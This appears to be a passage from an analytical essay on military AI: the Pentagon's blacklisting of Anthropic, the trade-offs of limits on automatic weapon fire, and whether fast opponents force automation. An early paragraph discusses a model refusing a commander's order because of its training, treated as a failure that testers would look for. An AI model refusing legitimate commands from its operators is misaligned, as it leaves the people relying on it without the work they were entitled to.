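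On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the case.

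Katsas's concern is a real engineering problem. If a model coordinates a ship's defences and refuses a command, sailors may die. The June memorandum is meant to prevent this by requiring that no vendor be able to disable a military AI system. That covers remote shutdown, but a model can also refuse because of its training, without any intervention by the vendor. Testers would have to look for such refusals as they do for other failures.

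The government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like ordinary hardware. This helps explain why the Pentagon distrusts a vendor's hidden restrictions. It also supports Anthropic's case, because opacity that keeps the Pentagon from checking a model for unwanted refusals would also keep it from checking for unwanted attacks.

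The ban on fully autonomous weapons was narrow. Officers made the final decisions during the Iran war, so the ban did not prevent Claude from being used alongside Maven in work close to the choice of targets.

### What each design limit costs

Engineers and commanders can restrict a weapon without waiting for a treaty or a contract. Most of the options cost less time than a full review, and each leaves some errors alone:

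| Limit | Time it costs during an attack | Errors it can stop | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted target types, area and duration | Almost none | Attacks outside the limits | Wrong labels inside them |
| Advance approval for defined threats | Almost none | Errors an officer can foresee | Changes since the approval |
| Veto window | The length of the window | Errors someone notices in time | Everything if the officer is busy |
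| Two-person approval | The slower reviewer's time | Errors one reviewer misses | Errors both make |
| Quick abort, slow attack | No extra time to abort; normal approval to attack | Late signs that a target is wrong | Errors the sensors can't see |

Restricting where and when a weapon operates is probably the best bargain. Suppose ten harmless aircraft an hour pass within range of the air-defence battery, and its software wrongly treats 1% of them as hostile. If the battery fires automatically all day, it will engage

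$$10 \times 24 \times 0.01 = 2.4$$

harmless aircraft a day. If the crew uses automatic mode only during a 20-minute raid, the figure falls to 0.033, or one wrong engagement in 30 raids. Covering only a sector with a tenth of the traffic reduces it to one in 300. The crew pays in coverage, because the battery won't fire automatically at a missile from another direction.

Restricting automatic fire by target type involves a similar trade-off. A rule allowing automatic fire only at objects faster than 400 m/s would protect airliners, which fly at about 250 m/s, but it would leave every subsonic cruise missile to the officer, who has 30 seconds for each.

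Advance approval lets an officer decide before an attack, when there is more time to think. For example, the officer could approve automatic fire at anything that dives on the base above a set speed, after checking that no flight plan includes such a dive. The approval becomes less reliable as time passes, as the example of the scattered tanks shows, so it needs an expiry time and a geographic boundary. A ten-minute approval for one approach sector is much easier to justify than a standing approval for the whole country.

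With a veto window, the system flags a target and fires after a set delay unless an officer stops it. A ten-second window is too short if the officer needs 20 seconds to find the flight plan. Firing by default matters even more than the window's length, because if the officer is busy in a fifth of cases, the system fires at every wrong target in those cases. A veto therefore suits places where almost everything the system flags is hostile.

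Two-person approval catches some errors that one person misses, although an earlier section showed how quickly this benefit shrinks when the second reviewer follows the first. It also adds refusals. If each officer wrongly refuses 5% of real threats and their errors are independent, a rule that both must agree blocks

$$1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%$$

of justified shots. For a building on a target list, a wrongful refusal usually means another look tomorrow. For a cruise missile, it means a hit, and the second opinion may not arrive in 30 seconds anyway.

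Under the last option, a person must approve an attack, but the machine may call it off without waiting for a person. This follows the law fairly closely, since attackers must verify their targets before they strike and cancel the attack when they see a mistake. It would also have helped in the case of the farmer whom software detected well before people did. Because the abort software can run on the drone, it works even when the communications link is lost.

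False aborts only slightly reduce the effectiveness of small attack drones. If 5% of attacks end that way, a drone that would otherwise hit 75% of the time hits about 71%, and the unit needs an average of 1.40 drones per hit instead of 1.33. When an interceptor aborts falsely, however, a missile gets through. Enemies might also learn to trigger aborts, such as by painting a protective symbol on a truck, which is one reason to keep the triggers secret and vary them. The software can act only on what it recognises. If it can't tell a soldier from a civilian, it could still break off whenever an extra person appears near the chosen vehicle, but this would cause many more aborts.

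### Sea and sky against the street

The environment in which a weapon operates may matter as much as how people supervise it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

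Ramos's central example is a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that a soldier infers intent from context, while a computer only compares pixels with learned patterns, and that more data won't fix this.

The contrast between sky and street is partly right, because aircraft carry transponders and fly on filed flight plans, and the open ocean contains few civilians. But several of the worst recorded mistakes happened in these settings. The Vincennes shot down an airliner over the sea, and Patriot crews shot down friendly jets in airspace with supposedly agreed corridors. "Sea" and "sky" are therefore too broad as categories. These cases don't prove that automation is more dangerous in the sky than on the street, since militaries have automated air defence far more than ground combat and so have had more chances to fail there.

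The number of harmless objects that resemble a target is a better guide to how hard a setting is. The Persian Gulf, with its airliners and tanker ships, can be harder than an evacuated stretch of front where the only moving vehicles are tanks. By that measure, a town full of civilians is the hardest setting, which agrees with Ramos.

The Khowst incident supports human judgment less than Ramos thinks, because human judgment failed there despite every advantage. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but wants it to inform the decision without making it. The claim that AI can never make such judgments is also hard to test, and AI systems have overcome many limits once thought permanent. A commander needs to know whether a given system makes fewer errors than soldiers do in the same situation, and there is no good public measurement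 of that. Until there is, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to remove the human from the decision.

Ramos also argues that no machine can take responsibility as Ramos did after the mistake, when Ramos told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Even if a weapon were more accurate, an army would still have to decide who answers for its errors, and the officer who activated it may have known nothing about the target.

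### Whether a fast opponent leaves no choice

Advocates of automation often reply that the enemy will determine how fast decisions must be made. The White House memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Just Security gives the example of the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator.

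But an enemy's faster decisions don't make its weapons fly faster. A drone that picks its own target is no quicker over the last 30 km than one with a pilot, so the officer at the air base has as long to respond as before. The case for automatic defence against missiles that leave no time for approval rests on the missiles' speed, whether or not AI chose the target.

Large raids create stronger pressure to automate fire. An enemy whose drones need no pilots can launch more of them at once. If 200 arrive together at 50 m/s, a single officer with 510 seconds has about 2.5 seconds for each, which is too little to check anything. The base then needs more officers or some automatic fire. It can still restrict automatic fire to one sector, one class of object and the length of the raid, so a swarm justifies giving up approval of each shot but not dropping every other limit.

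The argument for matching an enemy's speed is weakest for attacks on fixed targets. If the enemy starts choosing targets in seconds, a military should move its own people and equipment sooner, because rushing the review of a strike on an enemy building does nothing to protect them.

Two countries might both prefer to keep people in charge, yet each may fear that the other is cheating. Outsiders can't easily check, because the difference between human and machine control may be a software setting. The American firm Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack, Just Security reports. An inspector couldn't tell from the drone which rule its users follow. Logs of target selection could show this afterwards, but few states would share them with an enemy.

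A military can have selfish reasons for restraint even when its opponent shows none. If a faster system shoots down friendly aircraft, the military loses pilots, and it may also lose bases if Gallego's warning is right. An opponent's recklessness doesn't by itself make a military's own software more accurate. Removing a safeguard is worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping more threats outweighs the harm from more mistakes.

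Official incentives currently favour speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that under a Pentagon memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Unknown drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, so slow permission is dangerous. But the memo speeds up permission to have and use a weapon, which can take months. A base can receive its weapons sooner while an officer still approves each shot. The Senate draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, adding records of the risks of action. Commanders could use both sets of records to compare the harm caused by delay with the harm caused by haste.
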